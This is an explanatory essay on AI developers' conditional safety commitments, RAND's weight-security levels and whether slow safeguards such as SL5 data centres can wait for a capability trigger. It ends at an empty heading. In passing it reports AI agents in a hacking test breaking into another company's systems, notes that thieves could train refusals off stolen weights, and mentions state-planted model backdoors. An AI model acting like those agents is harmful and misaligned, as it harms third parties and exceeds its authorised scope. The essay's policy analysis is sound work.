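# Slow AI safeguards: whether developers can wait for a capability trigger before building them

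## Conditional commitments, security levels and the timing problem

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies that tie their safeguards to what their models can do. A model that could help someone build a weapon needs far more protection than one that could not. Under such a policy the developer tests each new model and adds protection when the tests indicate danger. But some protections take much longer to put in place than others. A developer can write and tune a filter on users' requests in months, while constructing a building that can keep out a foreign intelligence service and staffing it with vetted people may take years. If the developer starts that work only when a test comes back positive, it may finish after the danger has arrived.

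### What a thief gets

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The research organisation RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The only other thing a thief needs is the architecture, the layout of calculations that uses the weights, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

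Most of a developer's other safeguards depend on nobody else having the model's weights. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and screens what users type and what the model returns. The screening runs on the developer's own computers, so a stolen copy comes without it. The copy keeps the refusal training, but Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, points out that anyone with the weights could undo it. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calls the official service a front door and theft a back door, and notes that a model may refuse everyone who asks it for a weapon through the service and still be open to anyone who steals it and trains the refusals off. The developer cannot take back a leaked model. RAND had already counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among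 the most capable of its time.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has capability X, protection Y must be in place. If it is not, the developer will delay the model's release, its further development, or both.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through the example of a model that can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, such as a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first signs that the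 capability is near.

A capability trigger is a test result or judgement that a model has reached, or is near, a named capability. (Karnofsky calls the capability itself a "tripwire".) No developer can directly test whether a model would enable novices to make and release a biological or chemical weapon. That would mean giving novices the model, some money and basic equipment, then counting how many succeeded compared with a control group that had no model. Developers instead use proxies, most often sets of biology and chemistry questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much help with harder questions. A good score is less informative, so someone has to judge whether the model is close to the dangerous capability. This is one reason some policies include a buffer, a margin that makes the trigger fire before the model reaches that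 capability.

Triggers of this kind have fired. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It also reports applying the safeguards as a precaution to some models that had clearly approached a threshold, when no one was sure they had passed it.

Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dates the first formulation of the idea to METR's work in early 2023, with advice from the researcher Paul Christiano and others. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company published its policy on 19 September 2023, promising to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever their capabilities got ahead of its safety procedures. METR published its own explanation a week later, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind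 adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and traces the new rules for AI developers in California, New York and the European Union partly to these documents.

Timing was an issue from the start. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR wrote that a good policy should settle, among other things, whether the developer is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly. METR also conceded that the most extreme capabilities, such as the automation of AI research, might require advances in safety and security that would take a long and unpredictable time. For those cases, it proposed a pause of indefinite length.

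### RAND's five levels

A promise to keep weights safe means little unless the developer specifies which attackers it will protect them against. Painter describes RAND's report as very influential on how companies specify this. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five security levels, each by the attacker it is meant to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Who that includes |
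|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones making untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
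| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority |

The gap between SL4 and SL5, the top two security levels, is much larger than the numbering suggests. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a project on scenarios for AI progress, describes an SL4 attacker as having about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. An SL5 attacker has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, along with state infrastructure built up over decades.

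RAND's definitions also become more cautious at higher levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its attacker, or most of that attacker's attempts, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attempts. RAND attached a list of measures to each level, and its interviewees largely agreed about the lists for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. It is therefore clear which attacker a developer promising SL5 has to stop, but much less clear which measures would be enough.

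The weapon example needs protection against terrorists, which puts it at around SL3. Other capabilities require the higher levels. Painter's example of a model that needs security against states is one that can automate AI research, because once AI systems are improving AI systems, it becomes very hard to rule out any other danger. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, likewise say that a primary use for SL5 is to protect a developer approaching fully automated AI research.

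The slow work is also at SL5. Except when a model is serving users, its weights must be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, nobody may go near them unsupervised, and the hardware must come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought the necessary defences might take, for example, five years to develop and deploy.

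### The inequality

Whether a trigger comes early enough depends on two lengths of time. Lead time runs from deciding to build a safeguard to having it work. Warning time runs from the trigger firing to the moment the developer needs the safeguard. For a developer that does nothing until the trigger fires and then decides at once, the safeguard will be ready only if

warning time ≥ lead time.

If warning time is the shorter of the two, the difference is the shortfall, the period in which the developer needs the safeguard and does not have it:

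shortfall = lead time − warning time.

Suppose a trigger gives six months' warning and the developer needs two safeguards: a filter against misuse, which takes four months to build, and a secure facility for the weights, which takes 30. (These numbers and the variations on them below are invented.) If the developer runs the right test and starts building both safeguards the day it gets the result, the filter will be ready two months early, but the facility will be 24 months late.

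Under an if-then commitment, a developer facing the 24-month shortfall must stop and wait until the safeguards are built. This makes the shortfall safe, or at least safer, but it means standing still for two years in a fast-moving industry, and it is unclear how many developers would accept that. METR itself suggested that policies might include an exception for a developer that judges its rivals' progress to be the greater danger. A developer that uses the exception, or breaks its promise, will have a dangerous model and inadequate security for the length of the shortfall.

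Six months also overstates the time available to build the facility, which takes longer to build than the filter but is needed sooner. In METR's account of the bioweapons case, a developer needs restrictions on misuse before it deploys the model, but needs strong security before it is safe to build the model at all, because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. If training ends three months before release, a trigger that leaves six months to build the filter leaves only three to build the facility, and the shortfall grows to 27 months.

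The inequality does not depend on when the capability arrives. Someone who expects it next year and someone who expects it in 2040 can agree that six months is too short to construct a building that takes thirty. Karnofsky and Painter both count this as a strength of if-then commitments, because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still make the same promise.

The trigger is set below the dangerous capability, so warning time depends on how fast models improve from one to the other. If progress doubles in speed, six months of warning become three, and a filter that takes four months to build is finished a month late instead of two months early. METR expected the automation of AI research to accelerate progress quickly, so warning would be least dependable for a model capable of it. That is also the model for which a developer would most want SL5, the slowest safeguard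 on the list.

If the inequality fails, the developer must again plan around a date. To have the facility ready on time in the first version of the example, the developer would have to start 24 months before the trigger fires, relying only on a forecast of when the capability will come, with no test result.

There are three main views of what a developer should do about this. The first is that it should wait for the trigger anyway, to avoid paying for protection against capabilities that may be far off or never come. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to begin the slow work now, because it can't be done at short notice, and so keep open the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026, now holds that a company acting alone should commit to goals that are hard but achievable, and recommend the more demanding safeguards for the whole industry.

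## The case for waiting for a capability trigger

The main defenders of waiting for a trigger think developers can start preparing a safeguard before the trigger but don't have to have it in place until then. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that a risk needs no if-then commitment if quick, cheap measures can deal with it, because a developer can take those measures as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. Karnofsky reserves the commitments for safeguards that are very costly or need a lot of preparation, such as strong security for model weights.

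### A promise that both sides can make

Karnofsky argued in 2024, before a change of view in 2026, that an if-then commitment could be "an appealing compromise" between people who think AI could soon give novices expert help with weapons and people who think this is a very long way off or will never happen. The first group expects the commitment to bring serious safeguards soon. The second would see heavy spending on protection now as a waste of money, but the commitment requires them to accept little more than testing, and they expect almost nothing to come of it.

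Painter argues that people who think the dangers are far away, or "just generically BS", shouldn't be upset by such a policy, because if they are right it will never require the company to do anything. If they are wrong, the company has at least decided in advance how to respond. Painter also thinks the commitments improve the debate. Arguments about the speed of AI progress tend to come down to intuition, but people can discuss a particular threat, how to test for it and what protection it would require without agreeing on how fast AI will progress.

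The burden that sceptics want to avoid can be large. Some companies have reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees, and Painter had heard from one person that meeting the stronger security requirements might mean stopping research and moving all 30 staff onto security. A company in that position has good reason to want evidence that the security is needed before it commits.

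A developer that waits can also learn which threats are real. Karnofsky expected that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that the most important risk might be one nobody had thought of. Painter says some early policies referred to AI systems that could spread across the internet and fund themselves through fraud. Painter later came to worry more about AI that automates AI research, a danger missing from the first policies. A developer that had built expensive defences against self-spreading systems might have regretted it.

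This argument is weakest for the slowest safeguards. As Karnofsky points out, many threats call for similar protection, and strong security for model weights would plausibly help even against risks nobody has identified yet. A secure facility protects whatever model is inside it. A developer that waits may learn how strong the facility has to be, but it is unlikely to learn that it needs a different kind of safeguard.

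The final argument for waiting is that promising to act at a trigger leads companies to prepare before it fires. Painter says that without such a promise, a company's leaders tend to regard model development as essential to the business and security as a nice extra. Once they have promised not to pass a certain capability level without specific protections, they see that security might one day become the "rate-limiting step" on new models, and they hire more people for it. Painter reports having seen this happen. Karnofsky quotes a similar statement from Anthropic, which said its security and safety teams had to expand hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

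This testimony comes from people close to the companies. METR advises many of them on these policies, and Karnofsky discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage. Still, the claim is believable, and it matters for lead time because a company that already has a large security team can start a big project sooner than one that has to recruit the team first. But commissioning a building is a much bigger step than hiring engineers, and neither Karnofsky nor Painter gives an example of a company that commissioned one because of a promise.

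### A roadmap needs a date

For safeguards that take a long time to build, Karnofsky relies first on planning. A company that predicts its future models' capabilities could turn its commitment into a roadmap, which Karnofsky words as "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years". It would then give its teams enough people and money to have the protection ready by that time. Painter likewise thinks the main practical product of these policies is a roadmap of the protections a company will need by the time each capability arrives.

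N is a forecast. Suppose that a secure facility takes 30 months to build, as in the previous section's invented example, and that the company's head of security expects the dangerous capability in three years while its head of research expects it in eight. Both can agree to the same if-then commitment, but they will disagree again as soon as somebody asks for the money to build, because construction has to begin in six months on the first forecast and can wait five and a half years on the second.

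With if-then commitments, rival companies, governments and critics therefore don't have to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive. Each developer still has to form its own view and spend money based on it, and the commitment doesn't reveal that view to anyone else. Two companies could adopt the same wording and start building safeguards five years apart, and until the trigger was met, an outsider could not fairly accuse either of breaking its commitment.

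OpenAI once included a forecast in its trigger. Under the first version of its policy, from December 2023, which Karnofsky quotes, the company would strengthen its security if it reached, or was "forecasted to reach", a high level of risk, and would finish by the time it got there. This suits slow safeguards better than a trigger based on testing, because a company can forecast years ahead but can only test a model that exists. However, the quoted passage sets no minimum period for the forecast, so a company could comply by forecasting only three months ahead.

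The second device is the buffer, but how many months it provides depends on how fast models improve. If the roadmap is wrong and the buffer is too small, the developer has to resort to a pause.

### How long a developer can stand still

A pause must last as long as the shortfall, so whether a company can bear it depends on which safeguard is missing.

OpenAI's policy led to a pause in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On security, the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability in biology and chemistry triggers security controls,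 but that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies the Critical threshold to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI was already dealing with a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

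OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then the company had halted reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical threshold and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

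This is good evidence for the defenders of waiting. OpenAI, a leading developer, found a dangerous capability, stopped some of its most important work and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring also took a lot of computing power to run, which OpenAI estimated at roughly an extra 20% of what the monitored models used.

But OpenAI stopped for weeks, and it could build the safeguards in that time. It isolated the environments in which models run code, cut more of them off from the internet, extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On one set of tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The measures OpenAI announced on 7 August included stronger protection and encryption for model weights, but no new building,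 newly vetted workforce or new hardware supplier.

On the same dates, a slow safeguard would have led to a pause of years. In February, six months before the announcement about Astra, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Suppose it had started building the 30-month facility that day and had promised not to go past the Critical threshold until the facility was in place. The facility would have been ready in August 2028, after a pause of two years. If the safeguard had instead taken five years, RAND's example for SL5, the pause would have lasted until February 2031.

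A company can absorb a three-week delay to one model, but a two-year delay would leave it without new models to sell and give its customers and researchers every reason to move to a rival. Karnofsky wrote that voluntary promises were unlikely, in the long run, to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. The 2024 essay relies on regulation, and probably international coordination, to do that.

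A pause also protects less against theft than against misuse, because delaying a release does not stop a spy from copying the weights. Karnofsky's rule against even storing a model that the developer cannot protect would address this, but OpenAI kept Astra and continued smaller-scale training while it improved its defences. To prevent theft without deleting anything, a developer has to pause before the dangerous model exists, which requires a buffer large enough to provide advance warning.

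### Competitors who do not stop

The longer a pause lasts, the more likely it is that someone else will build the same model. Karnofsky suggests that early, voluntary commitments can include an escape clause that lets a developer stop following them if a company that does not follow them is close to building more capable models. In 2024 he hoped this was not imminent, because the next generation of leading models seemed likely to come from a few developers, all of which had shown interest in if-then commitments.

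A developer is most likely to need the clause when its safeguards are slow to build. Suppose a rival is a year behind and has made no promises. If the leading developer pauses for three weeks, it keeps nearly all of its lead. If it pauses for 24 months, the rival catches up halfway through, and the leader can then argue that pausing no longer prevents the capability from existing.

Painter defends the clause by arguing that stopping may do no good if models that could cause a catastrophe are already widely available. In that case, a careful developer adds little risk by continuing, and may even increase the risk by standing aside. Painter thinks developers will "very likely" come under pressure to cross their own lines because someone else is crossing them, and wants them to be open about it when they cross them.

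Under the METR wording that Karnofsky quotes, the developer must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It would ask the US government for input, work with governments to limit all developers including itself, and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Painter hopes that if several companies publicly admit they are exceeding limits they would have loved to be held to, governments will recognise a familiar collective action problem and impose those limits on everyone.

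It is better for a company to admit this than to pretend it has the risk under control. But the admission doesn't protect the weights, and new laws also take time. Karnofsky comes close to spelling out a circularity here as well. Reckless groups gain an advantage if they can steal weights from careful ones, so a developer with weak security may create the competitor that allows it to use its escape clause. Painter concludes from the same pressure that the faster researchers make strong security available, the less often a developer will have to choose between stopping and breaking its promise.

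Under its current framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, a news report on the 2025 revision.

Google's ordinary rules take competitors' behaviour into account. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) recommends a security level for each of five capabilities. The levels follow RAND's scale, except that Google adds "SL2+". This is SL2 with extra measures, such as background checks on staff with sensitive access, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

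| What the model can do | Security that Google recommends |
|---|---|
| Help people with few or moderate resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | SL2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ |
| Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | SL3 |
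| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 |

Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks. But it thinks that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm from a theft, and that security above SL2+ is therefore probably not worth the lost innovation. It recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, despite this drawback, because a thief with enough computing power might quickly use the model to develop something far more dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5, one level higher, for a developer approaching the same point.

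If the security is not ready, Google has more than one way to proceed. In the first version of the framework, which Karnofsky quotes, it committed to pausing deployment or development, or to adding further protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. Under version 3.1, Google can continue developing a model that has reached one of the five capabilities if the model's weights have the recommended security, or if Google otherwise judges the security adequate. One ground for judging it adequate is that it at least matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. Google could therefore use SL2+ security while continuing to develop a model that automates its own researchers, provided that its competitors' security was no better. Unlike a developer using METR's clause, Google would not have to declare an emergency, although it aims to inform governments when a model poses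 an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Google argues that SL4 security at one company does society little good if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another. This is a fair point about theft, but if every company reasons this way, each will find its security adequate compared with the others' and none will need to start the slow work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, judges the latest version of the framework an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

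The framework is also ambiguous about when the work should begin. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safeguards before models reach the thresholds, and it uses "alert thresholds" that should flag a capability before a model reaches it. But Google also reserves the right to wait until a model has the capability before choosing specific measures, based on the threats at that time. Waiting makes sense for a filter on users' requests, but a company that waited until then to choose the design of a secure data centre would be years late.

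### Limits for everyone

If competition makes a long pause unbearable, the obvious remedy is for all developers to pause together. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed something similar in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to move past each capability threshold only after demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place. The limits would change over time, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, takes this to mean that there are no limits at all.

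The proposal needs a measure of how capable a model is. Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. As Kaplan (2026) summarises the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

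A shared limit is attractive for slow safeguards because a company waiting years for a building would lose much less if its rivals had to wait too. But the wait would be just as long. If every developer starts building the 30-month facility only when it reaches the limit, the whole industry has to pause for 30 months, and every company has an interest in loosening the limit. Pachocki's milestone might not prompt the slow work either. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks in August, so a company could reach a milestone for understanding and monitoring its models while a foreign intelligence service could still steal its weights.

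A limit based on loss could still help a developer plan. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company that knew its own loss trend could estimate when it would reach the next limit and count back to when it should start building safeguards.

In a reply on 4 December, Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game. And a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. If Kaplan is right, a developer could stay below the limit for years and still reach the dangerous capability well before the date it had planned for, with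 the facility half built. A better measure would make the date more reliable, but the developer would still have to start construction before it reached the limit.

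## The case for starting before the trigger

A developer that starts before the trigger has to spend money based on a forecast. RAND conditionally recommended doing so in 2024. It said that if AI systems became much more capable over the next few years, protecting them would take investments "starting today", well beyond what companies were on course to make. RAND usually advises finishing one security level before paying for the next, because the cost rises steeply from level to level. But it advises an organisation that must climb several levels within a few years to identify the higher-level measures it can't build quickly, and to begin them while it is still working on the lower levels.

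### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's report, turned this advice into a plan for the US government in a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Nevo argues that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to protect them. Nevo therefore proposes that the White House lead a two-to-three-year "national AI security sprint" and share the work among government agencies.

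| Area | Main agencies | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Software | National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the defence research agency DARPA | Audit the code that AI companies depend on, replace insecure parts, and develop ways to prove mathematically that software is safe |
| Hardware | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department | Fund tamper-resistant hardware and trace where components come from |
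| Staff | CISA, with the agency that vets government personnel | Design screening for people with access to sensitive AI systems |
| Buildings | Defense Department or Energy Department | Study feasibility, run small pilots, then build full-scale SL5 data centres |
| Testing and intelligence | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Attack important AI systems every quarter as a hostile state would, and warn companies of threats |

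Nevo expects the full-scale data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, and gives no figure for the rest. The government would own them and run them with private partners, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Fitting a feasibility study, a pilot and construction on that scale into two or three years looks very ambitious. But Nevo thinks each measure is worth taking even without the others, and the pilots could house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous only after training.

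The plan is to have enough of the slow work done in advance that companies and the government could raise security quickly if a model turns out to need it. Nevo calls this optionality. The plan does not ask companies to work at SL5 straight away, and because nobody would have to use the new tools yet, Nevo argues that developing them would not in itself slow AI progress.

### SL5 as an option

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 under Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, exists to give US AI companies the option of SL5 security. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that these companies should be able to reach SL5 "in the coming years" and to activate it within three to six months of choosing to. In their draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues aim for 2028 or 2029 and allow six months for activation.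 They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, without implying that those staff endorse all of the draft, and the task force's 100-person technical group includes security engineers from leading AI companies. Thiergart now leads a lab that is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI developers, according to the research training programme MATS.

The task force divides SL5 by how long each part takes to put in place. Its first draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and the ability to vet and supervise staff, which a company would pay for based on a forecast that it will need them. The company could postpone restrictions that disrupt daily work, such as disconnecting the research network from the internet and removing most people's access to the weights.

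Developers have a good reason to leave SL5 security measures until later. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people in AI badly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. Staff would wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools, and would see fewer of their colleagues' results. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it consists of probing the most powerful model available, and fewer people would be allowed to do that. A company that moved to SL5 too early would slow its research for no benefit.

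AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety plans, makes a similar case for optionality and adds a second way to decide what to do first. AI will probably speed up some kinds of security work greatly before anyone needs SL5. Companies should therefore begin with the work that AI won't speed up much and whatever has to be in place before AI can take over the rest. Under this rule, construction would come early, while much of the code auditing and rewriting in Nevo's plan might wait.

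In the invented 30-month example, a company that had done 24 months of the work in advance would finish just in time after a trigger that gave six months' warning. But the task force counts its six months from the company's decision, so a company that spent two months arguing about what the test result meant would finish two months late. And if training ends three months before release, a six-month activation leaves the weights exposed for three months even if the company decides at once. A three-month activation, the faster end of the task force's original range, would prevent that exposure.

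### A forecast or a hedge

The target date relies on forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought AI might be one or two years from building its own next generation. They argue that at that stage a model's value would come more from its research inside the company than from serving customers, and that rival states would have strong reasons to steal it or sabotage the work.

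If these forecasts are right, 2028 or 2029 is late. In *Security*, a talk given two months after the task force began, Thiergart (2025) said that human-level AI might be less than two years away, but she hoped to have the option of SL5 within three years. She judged the effort "probably about three years late". The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably reach the automated R&D threshold before anyone reaches SL5. A planner using only the forecasts would have chosen an earlier year, so the date looks like a compromise between when SL5 might be necessary and how soon anyone could build it.

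Starting before the trigger is easier to defend as a hedge. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* gives a chance above 20% to a very fast path on which no company holds a decisive secret, and a chance of up to 70% to AI companies having at least 10,000 automated researchers before 2035. On those estimates, a facility finished in 2028 might be too late, might be ready seven years before it is needed, or might never be needed. Keeping a facility ready costs money, but finishing it late leaves a very dangerous model open to theft, and being one year late is better than being three. Unfinished work also has some value. The essay notes that security short of SL5 still reduces the number of groups able to steal a model, and that a leading state might at least try to stop a stolen copy from spreading.

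As a hedge, early spending is easier to justify on designs, chip features and pilots than on full-scale construction, which takes longest. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such preparations should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. Software audits, better staff screening and tamper-resistant chips easily meet this standard because companies already face criminals and spies. A data centre costing tens of billions meets it only if the government has other secret work to put there.

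Companies have made little visible progress. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. These are informal estimates from different people, and a company at SL3 today could already have the right chips on order and a secure building under way, but 2028 is little more than a year away.

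### The cost of keeping the option open

Developers replace their AI chips every few years, so they can't secure this option just once. Thiergart and colleagues find today's chips inadequate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor to keep other software out of their memory, and commercial chipmakers don't try to protect their chips against physical attack. New security features take years to develop, and an AI company has to ask for them before the chipmaker finalizes the design. Each time the company buys a new generation of chips, it must make sure the features are still there and still good enough.

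Buildings pose a similar problem. A shielded building will outlast the chips inside it, but a developer that moves its training to a larger site every few years must decide each time whether to give the new site the same protection. The draft standard keeps each protected set of weights inside a single site and warns that training across several sites may prove infeasible. A secure site large enough to train one generation of models might therefore be too small for the next.

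Some of the spending does last, because once a chipmaker has learned to build a security feature, later chips can include it, and companies can reuse facility designs and vetting procedures. This favours early spending on knowledge and pilots. *After Mythos*, a 2026 set of recommendations from the US policy institute IAPS, calls for a small secure data centre that would run models to find out whether advanced protection is feasible and what it costs.

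RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and argues that developers or governments could build an SL5 data centre now, with proven technology, if it only ran models that had already been trained. This is a real change from RAND's 2024 verdict, but the new design does much less than a developer's ordinary data centres. It has few outside connections and fixed software, and almost nobody may enter. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergencies and pilots.

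A developer with access to such a centre could lock up a finished model in a crisis, but would still need somewhere else to train the model's successor. A company approaching automated AI research, the task force's main case, would want to train successors constantly. The small, cheap version of the option is therefore much better suited to an emergency than to the situation behind the 2028 target.

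A safeguard that is prepared but not used may also fail when developers activate it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes a security team that announces its SL5 system is finished and tells everyone to start working in it. The author expects the arrangement to collapse under requests for exceptions from staff who can't get anything done. New internal software also tends to contain more undiscovered flaws than widely used public tools. Developers would face both problems at once during a six-month activation.

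Proponents have partial answers. Mock data centres let engineers practise, Nevo's pilots would carry real work for government clients, and the quarterly attacks would expose flaws before an enemy found them. All of this adds to the cost of the option, and even AI Lab Watch, which favours the idea, admits it does not know how high that cost would be. If companies must keep staff working under SL5 conditions for years to have the system ready, Nevo's claim that preparation does not slow AI progress becomes harder to defend.

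### Who pays

Nevo gives two reasons why companies left to themselves will spend too little on security. First, a company suffers only part of the harm from an attack. For example, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits are unaffected. Second, a company that spends heavily when its competitors don't will fall behind them. Ladish, whose rough guess was that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget, calls this a tragedy of the commons. Agreements between companies would help, but AI Lab Watch points out that a company has no good way to prove how secure it is, so each will worry that the others are doing less than they agreed to.

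Most proponents therefore turn to the government. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government must treat the companies' security as a national responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. Thiergart has suggested offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given security level. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, wants governments and philanthropists to fund research that every developer can use. Priorities include hardware that protects weights while a model is running and open designs that let a company's own staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it.

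Government help has its own risks. Ladish thinks companies can't reach SL5 without it, partly because only state agencies can test a defence as a hostile state would. But the US government has a poor record of protecting its own secrets. Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from its personnel files, including information that would help them blackmail officials. Ladish also fears giving any government sole control of such a powerful technology, and favours a partnership between government and companies, but admits to having no clear plan for one.

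Public money is also better at making SL5 available than at getting companies to use it. A government can pay once for chip research or a facility design, and every developer benefits. But using SL5 slows a company's research, and subsidizing construction doesn't prevent that. Brundage thinks no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of its research would be "simply untenable". A developer could reach the trigger with a finished facility and leave it switched off because its rivals were carrying on as before. AI Lab Watch wants companies to announce now what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to call for coordination when they fall short of it.

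### Doubts about the goal

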